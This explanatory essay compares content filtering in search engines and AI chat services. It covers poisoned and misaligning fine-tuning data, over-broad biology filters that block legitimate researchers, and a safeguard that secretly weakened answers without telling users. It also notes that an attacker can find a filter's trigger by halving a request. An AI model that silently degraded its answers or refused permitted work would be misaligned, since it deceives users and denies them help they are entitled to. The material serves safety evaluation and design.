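The experiment is limited evidence about dangerous knowledge, because the model already knew a great deal about Paris and European geography and only had to work out which city the documents meant. A model that has never read about a dangerous technique would have to reconstruct the technique itself. The filtered biology models apparently couldn't do this from the documents that remained, but stronger models will probably infer more.

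### Behaviour is harder to filter than knowledge

Engineers also filter the smaller collections of example answers they use to teach a model how to behave, but this appears to work less well than removing facts. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind studied unwanted habits, including confusion about the date, that a Gemini model had picked up from example answers written by another model. Removing a small set of these answers didn't remove the confusion, but having a different model answer the same prompts did. The researchers still don't know which features of the data carry the habit.

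*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training on well-behaved examples made four small models behave worse on the subject those examples covered. After training on examples about physical safety, one model's rate of bad answers on that subject rose from 6.9% to 18.3%. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that the same examples can be nearly harmless in one collection and harmful in another, so a filter that judges each example separately can miss the danger. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

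### What a clean corpus is worth

Document filtering is still worth doing. In the Bloomberg study, Llama-3-8B was four times as likely to give an unsafe answer when one of the paragraphs it was given was unsafe. In the test with chosen documents, Ministral answered 91% of the harmful questions correctly when a document contained the answer, but only 19% when the documents just covered the topic. An and colleagues also found that most of the attack prompts they had developed against models without documents failed once the models had documents.

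But automatic filters don't remove every harmful document. When Nawal and colleagues ran a safety classifier on their web pages, it flagged only 39% of those that directly helped with a harmful request. In *COMPASS* (2026), search agents with document filtering still gave harmful answers to 33.8% of harmful questions on average. Special training lowered the figure to 16.3%.

Judging the page together with the request works better. In tests by Nawal and colleagues, this method caught 86% of the harmful pairs and wrongly flagged none of 488 harmless ones. When the request was to summarise the same pages, the detection rate fell to 35%. The classifier apparently reacted mostly to the request, so an attacker who words the request innocently has a good chance of evading detection.

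A clean corpus guarantees only that the system can't copy a harmful passage from it. The model can still combine two correct doses, drop a warning or add something from its training data. Checking the documents comes closest to being enough when a pharmacy's system only displays whole leaflets, as a search engine would. If the pharmacy wants written answers, it should check its leaflets and also compare each answer with the leaflets and the customer's question.

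Filtering a subject out of the training data makes it hard to extract from the model, as long as nobody supplies the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could use this limit by training a model without sensitive knowledge and keeping that knowledge in a database that only trusted users can search. The company could then label, restrict or remove individual documents, as a search engine does, but it would still have to check what the model writes from them.

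## What can be done after a flag

A pharmacy that checks every answer from its chatbot must also decide what to show the customer when an answer fails the check. Search engines have an easier choice because they have other pages to show. They can move a doubtful page down the list, which search engineers call demotion.

### Moving a page down the list

Google doesn't publish its ranking formula, but a simple form of demotion would be

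score = relevance × (1 − d)

where d is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the page is spam. Suppose the best page for a query has a relevance of 0.90 and the next three have 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, with no doubts about any of those three. If d is 0.05 for the best page, its score falls to 0.86 and it stays on top. If d is 0.3, its score falls to 0.63 and it drops to third place. Removal needs a threshold, and a page just above the threshold disappears as completely as the worst spam. With demotion, a small doubt has a small effect.

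Google uses both removal and demotion, and not only against spam. When it receives many valid copyright complaints about a site, it removes the reported pages and can demote the rest of the site. It also demotes sites after similar complaints about defamation and counterfeit goods, and it demotes all content from sites with a high proportion of child sexual abuse material. In these cases, Google removes a particular page after a finding about it, but demotion also affects pages that nobody has complained about.

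A mistaken demotion usually does the reader little harm. If the NHS page on paracetamol fell from first place to fifth, the pages above it would probably give the same dose limit, and the reader could still scroll down. The harm to the publisher can be much greater. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was unfairly demoting news publishers under one of its spam policies. Demotion is weak protection when few pages match a query, since a demoted page may still come first.

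### When there is only one answer

Someone who asks a chatbot how many paracetamol tablets would be dangerous may be a parent whose child has opened a packet, or may be thinking of suicide. A chat service gives only one answer, so if that answer is risky, the service has to replace or change it and can't just rank it lower, as a search engine could.

| Remedy | What the user receives | What a mistaken flag costs | What can still go wrong after a correct flag |
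|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A short message | The whole answer | The user may reword the request and try again |
| Safe completion | General help without the dangerous detail | The detail | The user may combine several general answers |
| Rewriting | A new version of the answer | Some delay, and perhaps a useful passage | The new version may also be harmful |
| Fallback | An answer from a less capable model | The difference in quality between the models | The weaker model may give enough help |

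A refusal gives the parent no help. A partial answer can leave out the dangerous amount and tell the user to get medical help immediately if anyone has taken too much, even if they feel well, which is good advice for both possible users. Fallback to a weaker model achieves almost nothing here, because that model can probably give the dangerous amount too. Fallback reduces harm only when the danger comes from an ability that only the stronger model has.

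### Training a model to give partial answers

OpenAI used to train its models mainly to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) uses two requests about setting off fireworks from a distance to show how this can fail. Both ask for the same technical figures, but one sounds like an engineering exercise and the other slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's o3 model answered the first in full and refused the second.

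For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model to consider the safety of its answer instead. The model first learned from examples of full answers, general guidance without operational detail, and refusals that offered alternatives. It then practised writing answers, which two other models scored from 0 to 1. One score, s, measured how well the answer kept to the safety rules. The other, h, measured how helpful it was. The model's reward was

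reward = h × s

In an invented example, full instructions have h = 1 and s = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, which also gives 0.1. General guidance with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6, so training favours it. Intent still matters when a user announces a plan to hurt someone, and the model should then refuse even general information that it would give to others.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in safety training, using about 9,000 sensitive requests from ChatGPT traffic. The model trained on safe completions gave safer answers to ambiguous requests and was about as safe as the other model on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious requests also averaged more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this difference comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a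 refusal with some safety advice 2, even if neither helps with the task.

Human reviewers also preferred the new method. On a sample of 2,000 requests about illegal activity, they rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for refusal training. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The reviewers judged the answers without seeing OpenAI's rules, so their ratings are a useful check on the automated scores. However, they were judging answers to other people's questions, and someone who needed the missing detail might have been less satisfied.

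The method may also make the remaining failures less serious. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the new training.

When GPT-5 received the fireworks request that o3 had answered, it withheld the figures and suggested asking the manufacturer for them. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* points out that the user might be planning a holiday display, doing a school project or building explosives. All three get the same partial answer, which is safer than o3's but less useful to a professional who could have used the figures safely.

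### The risk of trying again

A service that holds text back can discard a flagged answer and have the model write another. Sometimes a small edit is enough, such as masking a phone number. But each new version gives the filter another chance to miss something.

Suppose an attacker's request produces a harmful answer 90% of the time, and the filter catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If the service refuses after the first flag, the attacker gets a harmful answer 9% of the time. With one rewrite, the figure rises to about 16%. If the service keeps rewriting until an answer passes, it becomes

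(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 48%

This assumes that every attempt is as likely to be harmful as the first. A model that is told what the problem was should do better, but a service should still limit the number of attempts and then refuse.

### Claude Fable 5's biology filter

Anthropic chose fallback for Claude Fable 5, which it launched on 9 June 2026. When classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the service notified the user. Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. However, the filter caught almost all biology questions.

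Anthropic's earlier filters covered only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for the new model explains why the company no longer thought this was enough. The company judged that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon, but this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed defences against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with specialists. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the model can make up for missing expertise.

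Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) places dual-use research, which can serve good or bad ends, between clearly harmless and clearly harmful requests. Anthropic wanted to catch the harmful and dual-use requests, but it deliberately made the filter broad enough to also catch questions that were very likely innocent. It calls this extra coverage a safety margin, which matters because people who want to make weapons can disguise their requests as ordinary research. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months.

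The launch drew an immediate backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users also complained that harmless requests triggered the filter and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

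In early August, Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, after consulting internal and external experts. It reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly reach Fable 5, which can help healthcare professionals with more of their clinical work.

With the 85% reduction, about 150 of every 1,000 biology fallbacks under the old version would remain. If the new classifier still catches every request that it should, at least 850 of the original 1,000 were unnecessary under Anthropic's revised rules. But Anthropic said only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use content, and it gave no figure for the requests it misses. The reduction therefore can't show how much protection the filter still provides.

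Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked on Fable 5 and now go to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was still unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. A basic question about the maximum dose of paracetamol should pass, but a detailed question about how an overdose poisons liver cells may be closer to toxicology.

After a fallback, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, so one mistaken flag can affect many later answers. Switching back may not help for long, because the request that triggered the filter is still in the conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* also warns that a file or search result can trigger the filter, even if the user typed nothing about biology.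 Users who don't want an answer from the weaker model can turn off automatic switching, so that a flag pauses the conversation instead.

A mistaken flag can also cost money. To discourage coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model has written anything. It charges separately for the weaker model's answer.

### Access for verified professionals

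Verification lets a service confirm who is asking, which it can't do from the request alone. In August, Anthropic enrolled the first participants in a programme that gives life-science professionals access to Mythos, the version of the model with some safeguards removed. Anthropic said it was working with the US government on the programme, and that other biology and chemistry researchers would have to keep using its Opus models for now.

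Cybersecurity professionals have a similar arrangement. Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, but its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, and a security team can apply for the one that suits its work. By November, vetted organisations in both fields could apply for Anthropic's most capable model, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

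Verified access restores the reusable label that generated text lacks. Anthropic can check an organisation once and apply the result to thousands of later requests. But the label applies to an account, not a text, so it offers no protection if a trusted employee misuses the model or someone steals a password. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, so verified users may also give up some privacy. Researchers without a suitable organisation behind them may be unable to apply.

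### Is fallback a form of demotion?

Fallback resembles demotion because the user still gets something useful after a mistaken flag, so a company can act on weaker suspicion. Under the earlier rule, the threshold for stopping an answer is C / (C + H), where C is the harm a mistaken flag does and H is the harm a correct one prevents. Fallback reduces C, which lowers the threshold.

For a refusal, the earlier figures of 1 and 99 give a threshold of 1%. If the weaker model gives an honest user 90% of the full answer's value and an attacker 10% of the help, C falls to 0.1 and H to 89.1, so the threshold for fallback is about 0.11%. The company can justify a much wider safety margin when a mistaken flag leads to a slightly worse answer instead of none.

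For a biologist whose task only the stronger model can do, C is still close to 1, so the weaker model's answer helps about as little as a refusal. This explains how Anthropic could describe fallback as far better than a refusal while many researchers experienced it as a ban.

Fallback also differs from demotion because a patient reader can still find a demoted page further down the results, whereas the stronger model's answer usually doesn't exist anywhere. The pages that replace a demoted page come from other publishers, but the same company controls both models, and the weaker one may also refuse. Fallback is also coarser, since it chooses among a few models instead of hundreds of positions in a ranking. Opus 5.5, for example, has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's and passes flagged requests to Opus 5. Fallback is a reasonable counterpart to demotion for everyday questions, but it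 is closer to removal for specialised research.

### The hidden safeguard

Search engines normally demote pages without telling the reader. Google puts a notice on the results page when it removes links for certain legal reasons, but not when it demotes a page. Secrecy about ranking makes it harder for spammers to learn which tricks work.

Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that was similarly hidden. The programmer Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original text of the system card, which Anthropic has since replaced. The safeguard covered requests for help with building the most advanced language models, such as designing their training systems or the chips they run on. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, and the user would not know. Anthropic listed several methods:

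- Changing the request before the model processes it.
- Adding numbers to the model's activations to push its answers in a certain direction.
- Retraining a small part of the model.

The hidden safeguard was aimed at people building advanced language models, though some reports misidentified who was affected. WinBuzzer described it as a defence against distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's original text contrasts the hidden safeguard with the visible ones for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, so biologists got a visible fallback from the start. The Anthropic system card's list of changes, dated 11 June, also refers to safeguards for "frontier LLM development".

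Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, more than 30% of their requests would be affected. They probably send far more than average, so the true share is likely to be lower, but the effect on a few users would still be large despite the small overall figure.

Anthropic's stated reason was that faster AI development elsewhere could produce dangerous systems without matching safeguards. It also had a commercial interest, since its terms forbid using Claude to build competing models. The system card refers to the first version as "competitive use safeguards" in a later section title.

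Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. WinBuzzer quotes the company admitting it had "made the wrong trade-off", along with objections from several researchers. The policy writer Dean Ball warned that the safeguard could silently damage many kinds of work, including his own. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access without being told.

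A serious security argument for keeping such safeguards hidden is that a visible flag helps an attacker find the filter's limits. If one sentence in a 1,000-sentence request triggers the flag, the attacker can send half of the text, see whether the flag remains, and keep halving until they find the sentence, which takes about ten attempts. If the service silently weakens the answer instead, the attacker has to judge the quality of each answer, which takes time and expertise. Anthropic warned that visible safeguards might be easier to evade and might produce more false positives while it improved them.

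Hidden weakening also harms people the filter wrongly flags. An engineer may waste days on bad advice, and a researcher comparing models may mistake a safeguard for a lack of ability. Neither can report a false positive they don't know about, so Anthropic loses information it needs to improve the classifier. Even users the filter never flags have reason to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate.

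When a search engine demotes a page, it leaves the page's text alone, and the reader can compare the other results. Silently weakening a generated answer is more like editing the page and presenting the result as the original, so the comparison with demotion doesn't justify it. If a service did this to an answer about paracetamol, the reader might rely on an answer whose dose is missing or misleading.

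The security argument justifies keeping the classifier's exact rules and scores secret. It rarely justifies hiding that the service has changed or replaced an answer, because users who aren't attackers may also receive the weakened version. A brief notice gives attackers some information, but a company can respond by limiting repeated attempts or reviewing the account.

### What users say about refusals and appeals

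Most evidence about users' experience comes from people who chose to write about it. A study led by Lan Gao, summarised by the University of Chicago, examined the policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than 1,000 Reddit posts about their filters. Users generally thought the tools blocked obviously malicious content well. They were much less happy about blocks on harmless creative work, such as violence in historical fiction. One user became "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings" and stopped using a tool. People with a grievance are more likely to post, so the study can't show how common these problems are, but it shows what bothers users.

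Many users complained that the same request could pass once and fail the next time, or pass on one account and fail on another. Some of this may be chance, since models vary their answers, and some may be intentional. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company considers "account trust signals" when trying to reduce mistaken blocks. Users who don't know this will see no reason for the difference.

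Users often received generic explanations, and few of the tools' policies spelled out how to appeal. The University of Chicago summary recommends clearer feedback, warnings in place of some blocks, and more openness about the rules, including lists of banned terms. Publishing the lists would help attackers as well as honest users, so giving a specific reason for each block is probably a better first step. A user who knows that their novel was flagged as a real threat can explain the purpose, and Zheng and colleagues found that such explanations brought more useful answers than arguing.

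Appeals also achieve less in a chat service than in search. If a publisher persuades Google to lift a penalty, the page can return to the results for everyone who searches for it later. Anthropic invites users to report mistaken blocks and uses the reports to narrow its filters, but reporting a block doesn't get the user an answer. Some users of other tools described appeals as very slow. A parent asking about an overdose can't wait for an appeal, so the first response has to be safe and useful even if the flag was wrong.

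## Measuring whether a filter works

A company can learn about some of its filter's mistakes from appeals, but appeals are a poor way to count them. A user whose harmless answer was blocked may complain, but a user who is given a wrong dose of paracetamol may believe it, and an attacker who gets dangerous instructions won't report them. The company therefore has to look for both wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed answers itself. Search companies have long measured quality this way, and some of their methods work on generated text.

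### How Google measures its results

Google starts with a written rulebook. The current edition dates from September 2025 and runs to 182 pages, according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026). About 16,000 people, called raters, apply it. Google's overview of the programme, *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), explains that outside companies employ the raters, who must pass a test on the rules and together speak more than 80 languages.

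A rater receives a query with its results and gives two kinds of score. Page Quality runs from Lowest to Highest and measures how well a page achieves its purpose. A page that sets out to harm or deceive people is rated Lowest immediately. Needs Met measures how useful a result is for the query, from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets. A page about the Turkish city of Batman is rated Fails to Meet for a user in California who searches for "batman", however good the page is.

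To test a change to its ranking software, Google draws a sample of perhaps a few hundred searches and pools the raters' scores. No single rating changes a page's position. Rijo cites 2023 court testimony by Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, who described an overall score from 0 to 100 for "information satisfaction". Nayak estimated that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower Google's score by about half a point. In another common test, the side-by-side comparison, raters see the results with and without the change and explain which they prefer.

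Google also runs live experiments. It turns on a change for a small share of users, usually 0.1% at first, and compares their clicks and abandoned searches with those of a control group. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* reports 719,326 search quality tests, 124,942 side-by-side experiments and 16,871 live experiments in 2023, which together led to 4,781 launches.

The choice of queries can reverse a test's result. *Search evaluation at Google* (Huffman, 2008) describes an update that made the search engine treat more words as synonyms. The update looked good on a sample that counted every affected query equally. When the team gave more weight to queries where the change would matter more to users, the update turned out to go much too far, for example by treating "small" and "big" as synonyms in Chinese.

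The weighted result is

average change = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where d is the change in quality for a query and w is its weight. Suppose nine queries improve by one point and ten people see each of them, while a tenth query gets worse by one point and 1,000 people see it. With equal weights, the average change is +0.8. Weighted by the number of people, it is −0.83. Position matters too, since a change to the top three results affects users more than a swap between the ninth and tenth.

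### How raters judge AI Overviews

Google applied its rating programme and side-by-side tests to AI Overviews before launching them. Its September 2025 rater guidelines added examples of how to rate the Overviews. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) notes that these examples seem to mirror those for featured snippets (extracts shown above the ordinary results) and knowledge panels (boxes of facts). Google told Search Engine Land that the update left its overall rating guidance unchanged (*Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*). Raters therefore seem to judge an AI Overview much as they would a featured snippet.

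This works reasonably well for Needs Met, because a rater can judge whether a text is accurate and answers the query without knowing who wrote it. Page Quality is harder to apply because it depends partly on the creator's reputation and first-hand experience, and a language model has no first-hand experience of taking paracetamol or treating a patient.

An AI Overview also takes longer to check than a snippet, which comes from a single page that the rater can open. The summaries that Xu and colleagues collected contained about 13 claims each, assuming one summary for each query that triggered one. A careful rater would have to compare each claim with the linked pages. A hurried rater might reward an answer for reading well and miss the errors that the test should find.

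*Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a new Google document, covers other checks before an answer appears and continuing evaluation afterwards, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. It also includes instructions for publishers whose content is misattributed in an answer.

### When the next answer may be different

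A rating of one generated answer can't serve as a label for the next. This is less of a problem for measurement than for filtering, because a chat service can estimate the quality of its answers from a representative sample. Google could do the same with its search results, even though, as Huffman wrote, it received many millions of queries a day that it had never seen before and would never see again.

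However, the same request can produce many different answers, so a tester learns little from checking one. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong dose of paracetamol in 1% of its answers. A tester who asks once has a 99% chance of seeing a correct answer. To have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once, the tester needs about 300 answers, because the chance that all 300 are correct is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

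Repeating requests is less useful for estimating the average rate of harmful answers across all traffic. If testers collect k answers to each of n randomly chosen requests, the variance of their estimate is

variance = B/n + W/(n × k)

Here B measures how much the risk differs between requests, and W measures how much the answers to the same request vary. If testers can check 1,000 answers, n × k is 1,000 however they divide them, so the second term stays the same. The first term is smallest when they check one answer to each of 1,000 requests. A company should therefore use many different requests to estimate its overall rate and repeat a request only when it needs to know how that request behaves.

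Two filters are easier to compare side by side than two models, because engineers can run both filters on the same saved exchanges. Suppose the old filter flags 5,000 exchanges and the new one flags 4,000, with 3,000 in common. The results differ on 3,000 exchanges, of which 2,000 were flagged only by the old filter and 1,000 only by the new one. Raters can read these to work out which filter catches more harm and which flags more harmless exchanges, but they won't learn how much harm both filters missed. If a filter makes the model rewrite its answers, the engineers also need new conversations, because the saved ones don't show what the model would have written after a flag.

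The weighting of errors has to change more. A search result may have a million viewers, but a chat answer usually has one, so severity of harm is a better weight than number of viewers. A filter's failure to catch an answer that recommends sixteen tablets a day should count for far more than its failure to catch a rude joke, though someone has to decide how much more.

### Ninety correct flags out of 5,000

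A low base rate also makes a filter hard to measure. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter flags 5,000 exchanges (0.05%), including 90 of the 100 harmful ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,910 | 9,994,990 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,000 flags are correct, or 1.8%. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges with the same number of flags would raise this only to 2%. For half its flags to be correct, a filter that caught 90 harmful exchanges could wrongly flag only 90 harmless ones, or about one in 111,000.

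Whether 1.8% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. It may be fine for the first stage of a cascade, where a flag leads only to a closer check. If every flag leads to a refusal, the service refuses about 55 harmless requests for each harmful exchange it stops. That can be worthwhile if the filter is blocking help with biological weapons, but unreasonable if it is blocking rude jokes.

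The company can estimate the share of correct flags with fairly little work. If raters read 500 randomly chosen flags, they should find about nine correct ones. Because that number is so small, finding nine would be compatible with a true share from about 0.8% to 3.4%. Reading all 5,000 flags would remove this uncertainty, leaving only the raters' mistakes.

Finding the ten missed exchanges is far harder. They are among the 9,995,000 exchanges that the filter passed, so raters reading at random would find about one per million. At $5 per review, finding each one would cost about $5 million.

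Raters are likely to find more misses if they concentrate on exchanges that scored just below the threshold. Suppose there are 50,000 of these, and they contain eight of the ten misses. If raters read a random quarter of them, they will find two misses on average, and each one found represents four in that group. The method fails for attacks that disguise harmful text so well that it scores close to zero. To find those, the company needs evidence that doesn't depend on the filter's score, such as users' reports, a different kind of classifier or people paid to attack the system.

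### What a low refusal rate shows

In this example, the filter refuses 0.05% of exchanges if every flag leads to a refusal. This figure is a useful upper limit on the share of exchanges it wrongly refuses, but it isn't evidence that the filter works. A filter that chose 5,000 exchanges at random would have the same refusal rate and would catch an average of 0.05 of the 100 harmful ones. A filter that was switched off would have a refusal rate of zero and catch none of them.

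Anthropic's probe-led cascade refused 0.05% of production traffic, but only the separate attack tests gave evidence that it stopped anything dangerous. Companies should publish both kinds of result for the same version of a filter at the same threshold. Otherwise, they could report a low refusal rate from a lenient version and a high detection rate from a strict one.

A low rate per exchange can still affect many people. In the example, the filter wrongly flags 0.049% of harmless exchanges. If such mistakes were independent, someone who had 1,000 harmless exchanges in a year would have a 39% chance of at least one wrongful refusal:

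1 − (1 − 0.00049)^1000 ≈ 39%

In practice, a filter's mistakes cluster, so most users may never see one while a toxicologist sees several a day, as the biology filter on Claude Fable 5 showed. A service should therefore also count refusals by user, language and subject.

The filter's refusal rate can also fall because people stop asking about self-harm after earlier questions led to warnings, which makes the service look better than it is. The rate also leaves out refusals that the model writes itself, which users may find just as annoying. Tests with harmless requests that sound alarming can measure both kinds of refusal.

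### Trial runs on live traffic

Google's live experiments depend on signals that a chat service often lacks. A search user who clicks a result and stays on the page has probably found something useful, but a chat user who leaves after one answer may have learned the dose they needed or given up in frustration.

A small experiment also includes very few harmful exchanges. If the service in the example tried a new filter on 0.1% of its 10 million exchanges, the trial would cover 10,000 exchanges, with an average of 0.1 harmful ones. Engineers could learn whether the filter refused too much, but they would probably see no harmful exchanges. A control group without a filter would also raise an ethical problem, because it would leave some users unprotected.

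A shadow trial, like the one Anthropic ran for its probe-led cascade, avoids much of this. The existing filter stays on, and the new one only records what it would have flagged. Because the new filter's mistakes don't affect users, engineers can run the trial on all traffic instead of 0.1%. They can then read a sample of the flags and choose a threshold before the new filter blocks any answers.

A shadow trial can't show how people react to being blocked. Honest users might rephrase their questions or leave. Attackers have no reason to work around a filter that isn't stopping them, so a filter that catches nearly every attack in the trial may catch far fewer a month after launch. Search engines face the same problem with spammers, who change their pages once a new spam filter starts to hurt them.

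### Reading other people's conversations

Someone rating a chat answer may have to read what a person told the chatbot about their illness or marriage, while someone rating a search result needs a query and some public pages. Search queries can also be very private, but they usually reveal less than a long conversation. Removing names helps only a little if the rest of the conversation identifies the person.

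A company can limit human review to users who have agreed to it, but these users may not resemble the rest. Suppose 40% of honest users agree and only 10% of those with harmful aims do. The share of harmful conversations in the sample will then be about a quarter of the true share, so a base rate of one in 100,000 will look like one in 400,000. Having a language model read the conversations protects users from curious staff, but adds the model's errors to the estimate.

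Outside researchers have even less data. Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025) point out in *From "Googling" to "Asking ChatGPT"* that chatbots have no equivalent of Google Trends. Some researchers have instead studied Reddit discussions to learn how people use chatbots. The most substantial analysis the paper describes covered more than a million sampled ChatGPT conversations and found that the two most common uses were seeking practical guidance and looking for information. That sample is large enough to describe ordinary use, but at the base rate in the example it would contain only about ten harmful exchanges.

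### One violation in 7 million queries

In May 2024, about two weeks after announcing the release of AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, Google reported in *AI Overviews* that it had found policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million of the "unique queries" that produced an overview. Google was responding to screenshots users had shared of absurd answers, including advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Some of the other screenshots were fake.

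Google's figure includes only violations it "found," so the true rate could be higher if others went unreported or undetected. Google gave the figure just after describing how it monitored feedback and external reports, but it didn't explain how it had searched for violations. Search Engine Land, in *Google explains how it is improving its AI Overviews*, restated the figure as the share of queries that "resulted in" a violation, which is a stronger claim.

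If raters check n randomly chosen cases and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. To support the stronger claim, that the rate is below one in 7 million, they would need to check about 21 million cases and find no violations, which is more than 1,300 cases for each of 16,000 raters. The figure therefore probably rests on reports, automated detection or both. An automated check can cover every overview, but if it resembles the filter that let a harmful answer through, it will probably miss that answer too.

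The rate is also measured per unique query, which counts a question once whether one person or a million people ask it. A harmful answer to a popular question therefore adds very little to the rate, although many people may see it. If violations occur mainly on rare questions, the rate instead exaggerates how often users see one. Google said that the bad overviews generally appeared for uncommon queries. Different people can also receive different overviews for the same query, and Google's statement doesn't include how it counted a query that produced both good and bad ones.

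Finally, many false statements are not violations, which Google defined as overviews with potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited information. It is unclear whether the glue advice counted. Google said only that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, and it gave no accuracy rate for either.

Later figures measure accuracy instead of policy violations. Xu and colleagues found that 11% of the claims in overviews were unsupported. With about 13 claims per overview, 78% of overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim if such claims were spread at random. They probably cluster, which would lower that percentage.

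Popular Science's *Study* covers research that found millions of wrong AI Overviews an hour. It puts Google's traffic at over 4 trillion queries a year, or roughly 460 million an hour. If one in 7 million of those queries produced a content policy violation, there would be about 65 violations an hour. This is compatible with millions of wrong overviews, because an overview can get a film's release date wrong without breaking any content policy. Google's figure is reasonable evidence that obscene or openly dangerous overviews were rare in May 2024, but it doesn't show how reliable an overview is on something like a dose of paracetamol.

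### Copilot and the 2024 elections

A fixed set of test prompts avoids both the privacy problem and the need to wait for rare events. Testers write the prompts themselves, send the same ones to each version of a service and compare the results. They don't need the company's permission or access to its data.

AI Forensics, the European organisation that published Çetin and colleagues' report, used this method in 2024 to examine how Microsoft's Copilot handled questions about elections. Copilot refused 90% of the prompts in English but only 28% of those in German. Anyone who tested only in English would have missed that the filter let through most German prompts. Three months later, the refusal rate in English had fallen to about 30%.

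Outsiders can't tell from such a fall whether Microsoft relaxed the filter on purpose or broke it by accident. The rates also don't show which behaviour was better, since neither a refusal nor a wrong time helps a voter who asks when polling stations close. To judge the filter, auditors would also have to check the answers that Copilot did give. The 2024 result doesn't show how Copilot behaves now, but it is a good reason to repeat tests regularly and in several languages.

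Recent audits have looked at other risks. From 19 May to 1 July 2026, Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media and technology for families, tested Google's AI Overviews and the more conversational AI Mode as children might use them. *Google Search* (Common Sense Media, 2026) concludes that the answers are "not safe enough to be kids' default answer machine". The group holds search to a strict standard because people base so many decisions on it, so its verdict reflects that standard as well as the answers.

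A fixed set of test prompts becomes less useful over time because engineers may adjust a filter until it passes them, or the prompts may end up in a model's training data. Replacing them all prevents this, but then nobody can tell whether a better score comes from a better filter or easier prompts. A company can keep some prompts unchanged and secret to track the trend, and regularly add new ones to look for new problems. Even then, the score measures how the system handles those prompts, not how often users encounter the problem.

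### China's rules for documents and answers

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets separate sampling rules for stored and generated text. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks, including subversion of the state, discrimination, copyright infringement and unreliable medical information.

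Before collecting training documents from a source, such as a website or a dataset, a company must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. It repeats the check after collection and then filters everything it intends to use. An appendix suggests how to assess the filtered documents and the model's answers.

| | Training documents | Generated answers |
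|---|---|---|
| What assessors sample | The stored collection | Answers to questions from a test bank |
| Minimum number that people check | 4,000 for each type of data, such as text or images | 1,000 |
| Minimum number that software checks | 10% of the collection | 1,000 |
| Share that must pass when people check | 96% | 90% |
| Share that must pass when software checks | 98% | 90% |

The software checks differ because assessors can sample a tenth of a stored collection, which has a definite number of documents, but not a tenth of all the answers a model might write. For the model, they have to choose questions instead. The test bank must have at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and the company must update it at least once a month.

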